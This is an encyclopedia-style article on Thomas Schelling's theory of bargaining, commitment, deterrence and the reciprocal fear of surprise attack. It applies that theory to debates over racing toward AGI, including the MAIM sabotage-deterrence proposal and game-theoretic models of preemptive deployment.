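# Schelling's theory of bargaining and commitment in debates on AI coordination

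## Schelling's theory of bargaining and its basic terms

Schelling's theory of bargaining describes how rivals who also share some interests influence one another through threats, promises and commitments. Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), an American economist, developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, during the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. He set it out mainly in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use his vocabulary to debate whether states and companies racing to build powerful AI could slow down together, whether threats of sabotage could hold back the race, and how AI programs would bargain with one another.

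### Schelling and the two books

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the central idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory. He had not read the book. Before he could develop the idea, he joined the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe after the Second World War, and for five years he kept seeing examples of it in negotiations over aid and arms. He moved to Yale in 1953 and published the idea as *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He later taught at Harvard, worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much to shape American nuclear strategy, and shared the 2005 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with the game theorist Robert Aumann.

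Schelling opened *The Strategy of Conflict* by complaining that the scholarly literature on deterrence could not compare with the literature on inflation or smog, even though deterrence had been the keystone of American strategy for a dozen years. He wanted a general theory of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, which would apply to wage talks and price wars as well as missiles. *Arms and Influence* applied that theory to military power, with long discussions of Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam.

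Schelling studied conflicts that involve some common interest because he thought nearly all conflicts do. Two sides have wholly opposed interests only in a war of extermination. Otherwise there is some outcome that both want to avoid, and each side's success depends partly on what the other chooses. For example, a successful strike does not ruin the employer, and it may never even take place. Schelling thought this was obvious until he heard from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had served as a defence minister in Britain's post-war Labour government. Strachey had known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side, but until he read the book he had assumed that one could always separate them.

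The result was an unusual picture of military strategy. *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, a critical essay in Military Strategy Magazine, describes it as a shift of attention from destroying an opponent's capacity to resist to changing his behaviour. Soldiers have not always welcomed this view. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that officers understand deterrence well but may recoil from the idea that their job is to threaten people.

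### A game of chicken

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

The game of chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

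| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A insists** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual yielding, the apparent compromise, is not an equilibrium, because if B is going to yield, A does better to insist and take 4. The crash is not an equilibrium either, because a player who expects the other to insist would rather yield and take 2 than insist and take 1. That leaves two equilibria, in each of which one player insists and the other yields. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one they will reach.

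In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. If the payoffs measure strength of preference and each player insists half the time, the other averages 2.5 whether they yield (getting 3 or 2) or insist (getting 4 or 1), so neither can do better by changing strategy. But they crash one time in four, and both average less than the 3 they would each get if both yielded. Players who cannot settle the matter by argument may still find a focal point, Schelling's term for an outcome that people converge on because each expects the others to expect it.

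Suppose that A, before B has chosen, throws the steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. A can no longer yield, so the top row of the table is gone. B can now yield and get 2 or insist and get 1, so B yields and A gets 4. A gains by having fewer options. This works only if B sees the wheel thrown in time, because otherwise B may still insist. If B throws out a wheel at the same moment, only the bottom right-hand cell remains, where both insist.

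The payoffs above are a standard textbook case, not Schelling's own. In the corresponding game in his 1956 essay, two players can reach either of two agreements, each player prefers a different one, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. There too the first to bind himself wins, and if both do so by mistake they lock themselves into stalemate. Schelling gave the example of people who bargain by post, with letters that bind the sender on signature but arrive only days later, so each may sign before receiving the other's letter. He added that knowing about this danger discourages people from committing. The advantage may then go to someone who is known to be out of reach, since news of the other's commitment cannot deter him from making his own.

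### Commitment, credibility and the strength of the weak

Throwing away the steering wheel is a commitment, a visible act that removes or penalises one's own later options in order to change what others do. A commitment is meant to make a threat or promise credible, so that the other side believes it because carrying it out would be unavoidable or worthwhile when the time came.

A plain declaration seldom achieves this. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He can say he will pay no more, but the seller knows he would. To make his claim true, the buyer signs an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling pointed out that the seller can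 still offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, so a commitment that can be bought out only moves the bargaining elsewhere.

Weakness can therefore be a strength in bargaining. Schelling argued that wealth, skill and force, which people tend to equate with bargaining power, can be handicaps, because others will expect a party that can concede to do so. In one of his examples, a stranger on the doorstep demands $10 and threatens to stab himself if the householder refuses. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Similarly, union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation may lose control of them, and can then truthfully tell management that a lower offer will bring a strike they cannot prevent.

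Schelling described several ways to bind oneself. The oldest is to burn the bridge behind one's own army. An army that has destroyed its only line of retreat has to fight, and an enemy who sees this knows that the army will. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of the Chinese Nationalists on Formosa (now Taiwan). Chiang moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island the Nationalists held close to the Communist mainland. The troops could hardly have evacuated the island under fire, so they would have had to defend it, and Schelling thought the United States would probably have had to help them.

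A more common device is to stake one's reputation. Schelling read the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which Congress backed the island's defence, as a public ceremony aimed mainly at Moscow and Beijing. It made retreat harder for the United States. A government that backs down on one such pledge gives its rival reason to doubt the others. Pledges also become less convincing the more often they are made. Schelling wrote that Congress would "cheapen the currency" if it passed such a resolution for every small piece of territory. Reputation binds a party only when others can observe both its first demand and the final settlement, because otherwise they cannot tell whether it retreated.

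A bargainer can also make a commitment credible by handing the decision to an agent. The agent may have instructions he cannot change, like a negotiator whose board will not meet again for months, or he may have incentives of his own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than the driver can, because it will handle many more accidents and needs its threats to be believed.

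The last device is to break a large issue into small ones. Two people might each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but each would be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own money. If they pay in many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each payment is a reason to trust that the next will follow. Threats can be divided in the same way. Few will believe a donor who vows to end all aid at the first serious misuse of funds, because ending it would hurt both sides so badly. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that the donor will carry it out. The opponent can also use salami tactics, which means advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke the response the whole advance would.

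### Threats and promises

Some threats need no special device to be credible. A country that says it will fight if invaded is only reporting what it would do anyway. A threat is harder to make credible when carrying it out would also hurt the person who makes it. If such a threat fails, he has no reason to carry it out, and the other side can work that out beforehand.

President Kennedy made a threat of this kind on 22 October 1962, after the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He declared that his government would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a nation in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Taken literally, this contradicted his administration's policy of fitting the response to the provocation. Schelling still thought the threat believable to a degree, partly because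 making it in the middle of a crisis made full retaliation somewhat more likely. When nobody would believe a threat of outright catastrophe, a government can instead make a threat that leaves something to chance, which is a threat to raise the risk of a disaster that neither side fully controls.

Threats and promises are both commitments, but the person making a threat must not let his adversary release him from it, because the adversary would do so. A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who needs it whenever an agreement leaves someone a reason to cheat. Promises can be surprisingly hard to make. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly swear never to go to the police, but the two may find no way to make the oath binding. For the same reason, being open to lawsuits is one of a company's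 legal privileges, since nobody would lend money to a firm that no court could reach.

A promise also fails if nobody can tell whether the promiser has kept it. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had not settled the base figures, so no country could have checked afterwards whether its allotment included a reward, and the scheme suffered as a result.

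### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from starting an action. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make someone act or stop an action already under way.

Schelling's model of deterrence was the Western garrison in Berlin. West Berlin lay deep inside Communist East Germany, and the 7,000 American soldiers there could not have held off the Soviet army. But they could die, he wrote bluntly, in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. They only had to stay where they were, which left the decision to start a war to the Soviet Union. The edge of the occupied sector marked exactly what it must not attack. The Western commitment failed where it was vaguer. The Western powers had never clearly committed to keeping the whole city open, and when the Berlin Wall went up, they chose to interpret their obligations leniently.

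Compellence is harder than deterrence, since the side that makes the threat has to move first. It must also set a deadline, because otherwise the other side can delay forever, and it must specify how far the other side has to go, because "go back" is a less clear demand than "stop where you are." Giving in is also more humiliating, because a government that dismantles something under pressure has visibly submitted, while one that never attacks can say it never meant to. Schelling suggested that vague or private demands can sometimes work better because they are less embarrassing to obey.

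The Cuban crisis turned from deterrence into compellence. American warnings against putting missiles on the island had failed, and by October 1962 Kennedy needed the Soviet Union to take them away. The naval blockade he ordered placed American warships in the path of Soviet freighters and gave Moscow about two days to decide whether to seek a collision, though it could not itself remove the missiles. Schelling admired the manoeuvre because, once the ships were in position, the United States could wait, almost as it waited in Berlin. He also called it good fortune that such a move was available.

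### Why a threat needs an assurance

A threat works by giving somebody a choice, so it must also assure him that he will be spared if he complies, which people easily forget. "One more step and I shoot" will stop a man only if he believes he will be safe when he stops. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that the pain must appear to depend on the victim's own behaviour. If the pain is coming anyway, the victim has nothing to gain by obeying.

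One of the small games in Schelling's 1956 essay shows that a threat sometimes works only when combined with a promise. One player, whom Schelling calls North, can cooperate or grab. The other, East, wants to deter grabbing by threatening to punish it. But if North cooperates, East's best reply is to exploit him, and North would rather be punished than exploited. The threat alone therefore doesn't change North's choice. To get cooperation, East must commit both to punishing North if he grabs and to not exploiting him if he cooperates.

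Deterrence usually provides its own assurance, since each day that the garrison in Berlin does not advance is evidence that it will not. Someone who demands a retreat of one mile has a harder time showing that he will not demand a second. Assurance fails most dangerously when an enemy expects a surprise attack whatever he does, because he then has every reason to strike first. If both sides expect this, they are in what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, where each may strike only because it fears that the other is about to.

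### From nuclear powers to AI

Three terms recur in the AI debates. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all of them. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. The rivals that these debates consider may be states, frontier companies or, in some arguments, the AI systems themselves.

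Schelling assumed parties who consciously calculate their advantage from consistent values, and he warned in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the result might be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it. A threat does not work on someone who cannot understand it or cannot control himself. Governments are harder to analyse because they do not think as one person. Schelling noted that Japan's surrender in 1945 resulted as much from shifts of authority inside the government as from anyone changing their mind.

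Messages can also fail. In the autumn of 1950 China tried to warn the United States that it would fight if American forces went on to occupy all of North Korea. The Americans missed the warning, misunderstood it or did not believe it, and the two armies were soon at war. Schelling also thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to make commitments. He wrote that in most real cases commitment depends on facts about institutions: who can commit, by what means, and how sure they can be that the other side will notice.

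People disagree about the same facts in debates on AI coordination. They dispute what must be true of the parties, their available moves and what each can see the other doing for threats, promises and commitments to work among states, frontier companies and AI systems as Schelling described.

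## The view that fear of coming second makes a race to AGI unstable

Some writers on AI argue that a race to AGI could end in war, or in the release of a system nobody can control, even if none of the racers wanted either outcome. Each would act only because it feared that another was about to act first. The argument goes back to Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became the ninth chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

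### The householder and the burglar

In Schelling's example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder means to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this, which gives him a reason to fire, and the burglar may in turn guess what the householder suspects. Schelling saw the same problem in business partners who could each run off with the firm's money, and in gang members who might inform on the others before the others could silence them.

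Schelling wanted to know whether this regress could drive two rational people to fight when each had only a small temptation to attack. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when he should not, whether through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war, and assumed that both players knew both chances. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. If each player's chance was 20%, both still did better to wait. If one player's chance was 80%, the other did better to attack in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, would attack even if he was rational. In this example, both players would attack once either's chance exceeded 50%.

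Schelling found that fear does not build gradually toward that point. If the basic chances are high enough to make one player attack, both attack; otherwise, both can see that they have nothing further to worry about. He got the same all-or-nothing result when the players moved in turn.

Schelling did find a spiral when people become gradually more ready to attack as they sense more danger. If the householder is nervous, the burglar sees it and grows nervous too, and each becomes more likely to fire. A group that decides by vote can behave similarly, as can a rational government that relies on an imperfect warning system. A system adjusted to miss fewer bombers will mistake more seagulls for bombers. When one side becomes more afraid of attack, it accepts more false alarms, which makes an accidental attack more likely and gives the other side a reason to do the same. Both would be safer with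 less sensitive systems, but Schelling thought an agreement to use them would be hard to enforce, because neither side could observe how long the other would wait to be sure in an emergency.

### When striking first pays

Let R be a player's payoff from peace, T from striking first, S from being struck and P from both sides striking. If p is the chance that the rival strikes, then striking is worth pP + (1 − p)T on average, and waiting is worth pS + (1 − p)R. Striking therefore pays when

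p > (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A player loses R − T by attacking a rival who would have held back, and P − S by holding back against a rival who attacks. Schelling's general condition also compares these two errors.

Suppose that each player's payoff is 10 if neither attacks (R), 7 if it alone attacks (T), −20 if only the other attacks (S) and −10 if both attack (P). Attacking needlessly lowers a player's payoff by 3, and failing to attack when the other does lowers it by 10, so attacking is the better choice once the probability p that the other will attack exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. Both players prefer peace, yet each must be at least 77% sure of it to hold back. The worse it is to be attacked while holding back, the surer they must be. If S falls to −50, the threshold for attacking drops to 3/43, or about 7%, and if S falls to −100, it drops to about 3%.

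By the same formula, the danger disappears if each side's weapons can survive a first strike and hit back. It then no longer matters who starts, so T, S and P might all be −10. The threshold becomes 100%, and neither side can gain by striking. This is why Schelling wanted measures against surprise attack to put protecting weapons ahead of protecting people.

If T is higher than R, however, a player gains by striking even a rival who is certain to hold back. When striking also pays against a rival who strikes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would prefer peace, but each does better by striking, whatever the other does, so they can end up fighting even if neither fears the other.

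### How people behave in first-strike games

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a laboratory game in which players had no reason to attack except fear or spite. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) describe the game in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*. Two participants each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds in which either could press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other's earnings and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Almost half of the participants pressed, nearly all of them within the first second. When only one of the pair could attack, 1 participant in 26 did, so spite explains very little of the result.

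Schelling's threshold can explain these choices. If both players try to press the button and each is equally likely to be faster, each can expect 950 yen. A player can then expect to earn more by attacking whenever the chance of being attacked exceeds 100/550, or about 18%. Almost half of the participants attacked, so a player who guessed this correctly could expect to earn more by attacking too.

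In their 2017 experiment, Mifune and colleagues gave 176 students 1,000 yen each and cut the damage from an attack to 500 yen. That raises the threshold to about 33%. Only 19.3% attacked, so the attackers would have earned more on average by waiting. The model predicts this fall in attacks, though the two experiments used different participants and time limits.

Fear can also build up over a longer relationship. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round, one player could wipe out the other's earnings and ability to strike. They found that participants strongly feared pure nastiness, although none was observed, and in some conditions up to 80% of participants struck. Players who came to trust each other were much less hostile.

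Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, then added an arms race. Their 228 participants played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, they could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar, and in any round they could pay $1.50 to strike. The player with more rockets survived a strike, and the other lost almost everything. If both had the same number, a strike ruined both. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of their opponents, would never have armed or attacked.

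| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When rockets were visible, one player pulled ahead in 17 pairs, and in nine of those the leader struck immediately. When rockets were hidden, the leaders didn't know they were ahead, and none struck. The three strikes that did occur in that version ruined both players, and one was a mistake. Transparency, which arms control usually depends on, was dangerous here because players could see when a strike would succeed.

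Students played these games for small sums, and the games leave out allies, domestic politics and the horror of killing people. They still show that fear can make people attack when they have nothing to gain from it. The arms-race game fits AI badly in one respect, because its weaker player could not strike without ruining himself, whereas a state behind in AI may still have nuclear weapons and skilled hackers.

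### What counts as a first strike in an AI race

Moving first in an AI race could mean attacking a rival's project, deploying a system before it is safe, or handing AI research over to AI systems.

Of the moves in an AI race, bombing a rival's data centres or corrupting its software looks most like the surprise attack Schelling described. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states threaten such sabotage to deter bids for superintelligence, relies on the same danger to restrain the race. In Schelling's example, however, the householder shoots the burglar so that the burglar cannot shoot him, whereas a rival that loses a data centre can still strike back with missiles and hackers. The attacker gains time but may provoke retaliation. The comparison would be closer if the AI systems in the data centre were themselves the weapons the attacker feared, because destroying them would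 then disarm the rival.

The same fear can lead a company to deploy early, though this involves no attack. A company that would prefer to test its system for another six months might release it now because it expects a competitor to release first. Economists also call this preemption, meaning that one firm takes a prize before another can. Such preemption is ordinary racing unless the winner could use the system to disable its rivals at once.

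Automated AI research resembles a surprise attack even less. A company that sets AI systems to design their successors may pull ahead faster, but this does not stop a rival from doing the same. The company can also automate the work gradually, so there may be no single step that a rival needs to preempt. However, a rival may see the shift to automated research as its last chance to attack before the leader gets too far ahead.

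### The case that the race is unstable

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made by Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Others dispute the first assumption, but Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts it should expect a race to be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. Either might prefer a limited attack on data centres and chip factories to certain subjugation, and might hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

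Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this risk, and they think all of them fail. If its rivals did not realise what was at stake, the United States would have no reason to race. If it tried to keep the project secret, a project of that size would still show up in its use of electricity, chips and staff. If its rivals expected to win, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Spies could erase the American lead by stealing the research, but security good enough to stop them would give rivals more reason to attack. Concentrating the work in a few guarded places would also make it easier to destroy.

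They see the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so they still think states can avoid it. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other holds back and prefers racing if the other races. The problem is then to give each side enough confidence that the other will hold back.

How much confidence is enough depends heavily on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, the reverse of what their argument requires. With those two numbers swapped, racing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will race exceeds 8/9, or 89%. But they also describe a government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% risk that China will build it otherwise. If the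 government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, and it would do so at any chance of a Chinese system above 10%. Katzke and Futerman reply that war and the concentration of power at home also count against racing, which would raise that threshold. Calling the race a trust dilemma doesn't tell us whether the threshold is nearer 10% or 89%.

A government might also misjudge the payoffs, as Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even if no AI could ever disarm a nuclear power, leaders might attack a rival because they feared it was about to build one that could. Miles Brundage similarly warns that such leaders might feel an "imperative to strike first." In Schelling's model, a mistaken fear on one side is enough to create instability, because the other side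 has to allow for it.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it makes competitors cut corners on safety and security. The experiment with hidden rockets suggests that Kreps's argument depends on what openness reveals. Rivals are calmer when they can see that nobody could win by striking, but openness may provoke a strike if it shows that one would succeed.

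Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a bleaker result for the United States and China. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. He then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes cumulative dangers to everyone, such as AI that escapes control. Root's starting point is more pessimistic than Schelling's, because each state would sabotage the other even if it did not fear being sabotaged first.

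Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, questions whether a shared danger would slow the race. He models the decision to deploy AGI as an investment that a player can make now or delay. Ordinarily, greater risk gives an investor more reason to wait. Tan finds that this reason disappears when the winner takes nearly everything and a failure would ruin all players alike.

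In a simplified version of the argument, deploying first wins a prize V unless the system escapes control, which has probability q and costs every player D. Deploying first is then worth (1 − q)V − qD. If the rival is certain to deploy otherwise, waiting is worth −qD, because the rival's system carries the same risk. Deploying is therefore better than waiting by (1 − q)V, however large D is. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". A larger D widens this region, because players expect a loss from deploying in more cases but still prefer it to waiting.

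The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival will deploy only with probability p, waiting reduces the player's expected loss from qD to pqD, which gives it a reason not to deploy. The prospect of a big enough disaster can then restrain both sides. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to start racing and a severe enough disaster makes restraint stable. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, so that the loss no longer falls on both players alike, and sharing the winner's prize.

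### Preemption or prevention

Much of this case concerns preventive attack, which is meant to forestall a later shift in power. The reciprocal fear of surprise attack leads instead to preemptive attack, which is meant to forestall a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, separated the two with a game in which one player is growing stronger but cannot attack. The players divide one prize now and another later. The rising player makes the offers, and the declining player can accept them or fight for both prizes.

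Suppose each prize is worth 1, fighting costs each side 0.3, and the declining player has an 80% chance of winning now. Fighting now for both prizes is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.3, or 1.3, to him. The rising player can hand over the whole first prize and promise part of the second, but he will have no reason to keep that promise once he is stronger, so the declining player fights. Both would have done better if the rising player could also have made a binding promise of 0.4 of the second prize. The declining player would have received 1.4, and the rising player would have kept 0.6 instead of the 0.1 he can expect from war. They fight even though neither has misunderstood anything and the declining player is in no danger of attack.

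In laboratory experiments, participants fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could commit himself, and when they could talk or met the same opponent repeatedly. These differences were smaller than the theory predicts. When fighting was very costly, wars almost disappeared if the rising player offered as much as he could at the start.

The attacks that Katzke and Futerman call preemptive are preventive. China would attack an unfinished American project because of what the United States could do once it had finished. Mueller also worries about preventive action. Brundage's case could be preemptive or preventive, since a state about to lose its deterrent might fear an immediate attack or only a weaker position afterwards. Tan's players preempt each other in the economist's sense, by deploying first.

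The two problems have different solutions. If the householder and the burglar could convince each other that neither wanted to shoot, they could both walk away. But a state that is falling behind may believe that its rival is peaceful today and still attack, because it cannot know what the rival will want after becoming much stronger. It needs either a promise that the rival will still have reason to keep then, or a slower shift in power.

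The two problems can also make each other worse. If the leader in AI knows that the lagging state has a reason to attack, the leader has a reason to disable that state's missiles or hackers first, which the lagging state must then fear. Schelling did not specify what gave his players their basic chance of attacking. A preventive motive could be the source, and if it raised the chance above the threshold, both sides would have reason to strike.

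## The view that threatened sabotage can restrain the race

A state that is losing the AI race may want to attack the leader's projects while it still can. Some writers think this motive could keep the peace. If the leader expects its rivals to wreck any project that comes close to superintelligence, it may decide not to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

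### The case for MAIM

The argument shares Katzke and Futerman's premise that a state with the only superintelligence might defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A government that believed this could hardly rely on its rival's good intentions. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. A developer might also lose control of its superintelligence, and that would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

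AI projects are also easy targets. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies guard their research poorly against foreign intelligence services, and a powerful state could delay deliveries of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that developers need to stay competitive.

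Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond along an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and, at the top, wider hostilities. The target can back down at any step. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own rather than assisting people, as they do today. They worry that this might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

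Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM is both a forecast that states will threaten or sabotage one another's projects whatever anyone advises and a recommendation that they should make this standoff safer. They could discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, allow inspections, build data centres away from towns, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they alarm rivals.

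### Deterrence or compellence

MAIM is less clearly deterrence than it first appears. It threatens a state that starts fully automated research and leaves alone a state that carries on as before, but carrying on as before already means rapid development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that AI systems now do so much of the programming in AI companies that the early stages of self-reinforcing improvement may have begun. Since companies can automate research gradually, the work may be well under way by the time a rival objects.

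The threat then becomes compellence, with the difficulties Schelling found in it. "Automate less of your research" is a vague demand, and to comply, the company's government would have to give up a national lead under foreign pressure, probably in public.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe something close to compellence when they discuss a state that keeps racing despite the threat. Its rivals would escalate their interference to show that they were prepared to go further. This resembles Schelling's advice to replace one enormous threat with many small ones, but the target must still guess what it has to do to make the interference stop.

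### Lines that rivals cannot see clearly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants states to prevent advanced AI development altogether. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), considers the lack of a clear red line the main flaw in the proposal. A good line is one that rivals can state clearly and monitor, and that a state must cross to do the forbidden thing. Automated research makes a poor line because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities may keep growing after training as people find better ways to use it. A foreign government has to judge all this largely through spies.

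Abecassis also fears that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. If those projections are right, rivals would have time to act, though they would still have to recognise that the process had begun.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. Espionage might solve this problem, because large data centres are hard to hide, but the first threats would then have to concern things outsiders can see, such as data centres and chip factories. Abecassis proposes drawing the lines there, although this would also delay useful AI. Hendrycks and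 Khoja largely concede his point by accepting that, if automated research proves too close to superintelligence, inspections could support earlier lines with more room for error.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Similarly, laws use words such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague, but expect continuing talks between governments to make the lines clearer.

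The example of the generals supports them less than it seems to, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed. Likewise, the United States leaves its response to a Chinese attack on Taiwan unclear, but everyone would recognise an invasion. With MAIM, nobody can be sure when the forbidden act has taken place. Delaney offers a closer comparison. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it expected no response.

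A vague line can make a rival cautious, so critics who insist on an exact one ask for too much. But vagueness also makes it easier for the threatening state to decide that nothing serious has happened, as the Western powers did when the Berlin Wall went up. A rival who expects this can use salami tactics, automating its research in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Law can use vague terms like "reasonable" because courts decide what they mean in each case, but rival states have no court that both would obey.

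### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

A state that makes a MAIM threat has to attack when it sees its rival cross the threshold for attack, whereas the American garrison in Berlin only had to stay put. A nuclear-armed rival then decides whether to retaliate, so the threatening state does not have the last move.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the risk of American retaliation makes a Chinese threat of sabotage doubtful. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also discourage sabotage by committing in advance to massive retaliation.

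Whether sabotaging an American AI project is worthwhile for China depends on how likely and how bad it considers American domination and war. Suppose China values domination at −100, a war at −200 and a peaceful end to the project at 0. Let d be the chance that the project would lead to domination, and q the chance that sabotage would lead to war. Waiting is then worth −100d, and sabotage, if it is sure to stop the project, is worth −200q. Sabotage is the better choice when q is less than d/2. China would therefore accept up to a 50% risk of war if it were certain of domination, but only up to 10% if it put the chance of domination at 20%.

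Strong evidence would make the threat much more credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over a seemingly harmless activity, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then, however, it might have little time to act.

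Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments need less persuading than this suggests. Intelligence services already spy on foreign AI projects, and military hackers prepare attacks on foreign systems as part of their job. Attitudes can also change, as they did toward mutual assured destruction, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930.

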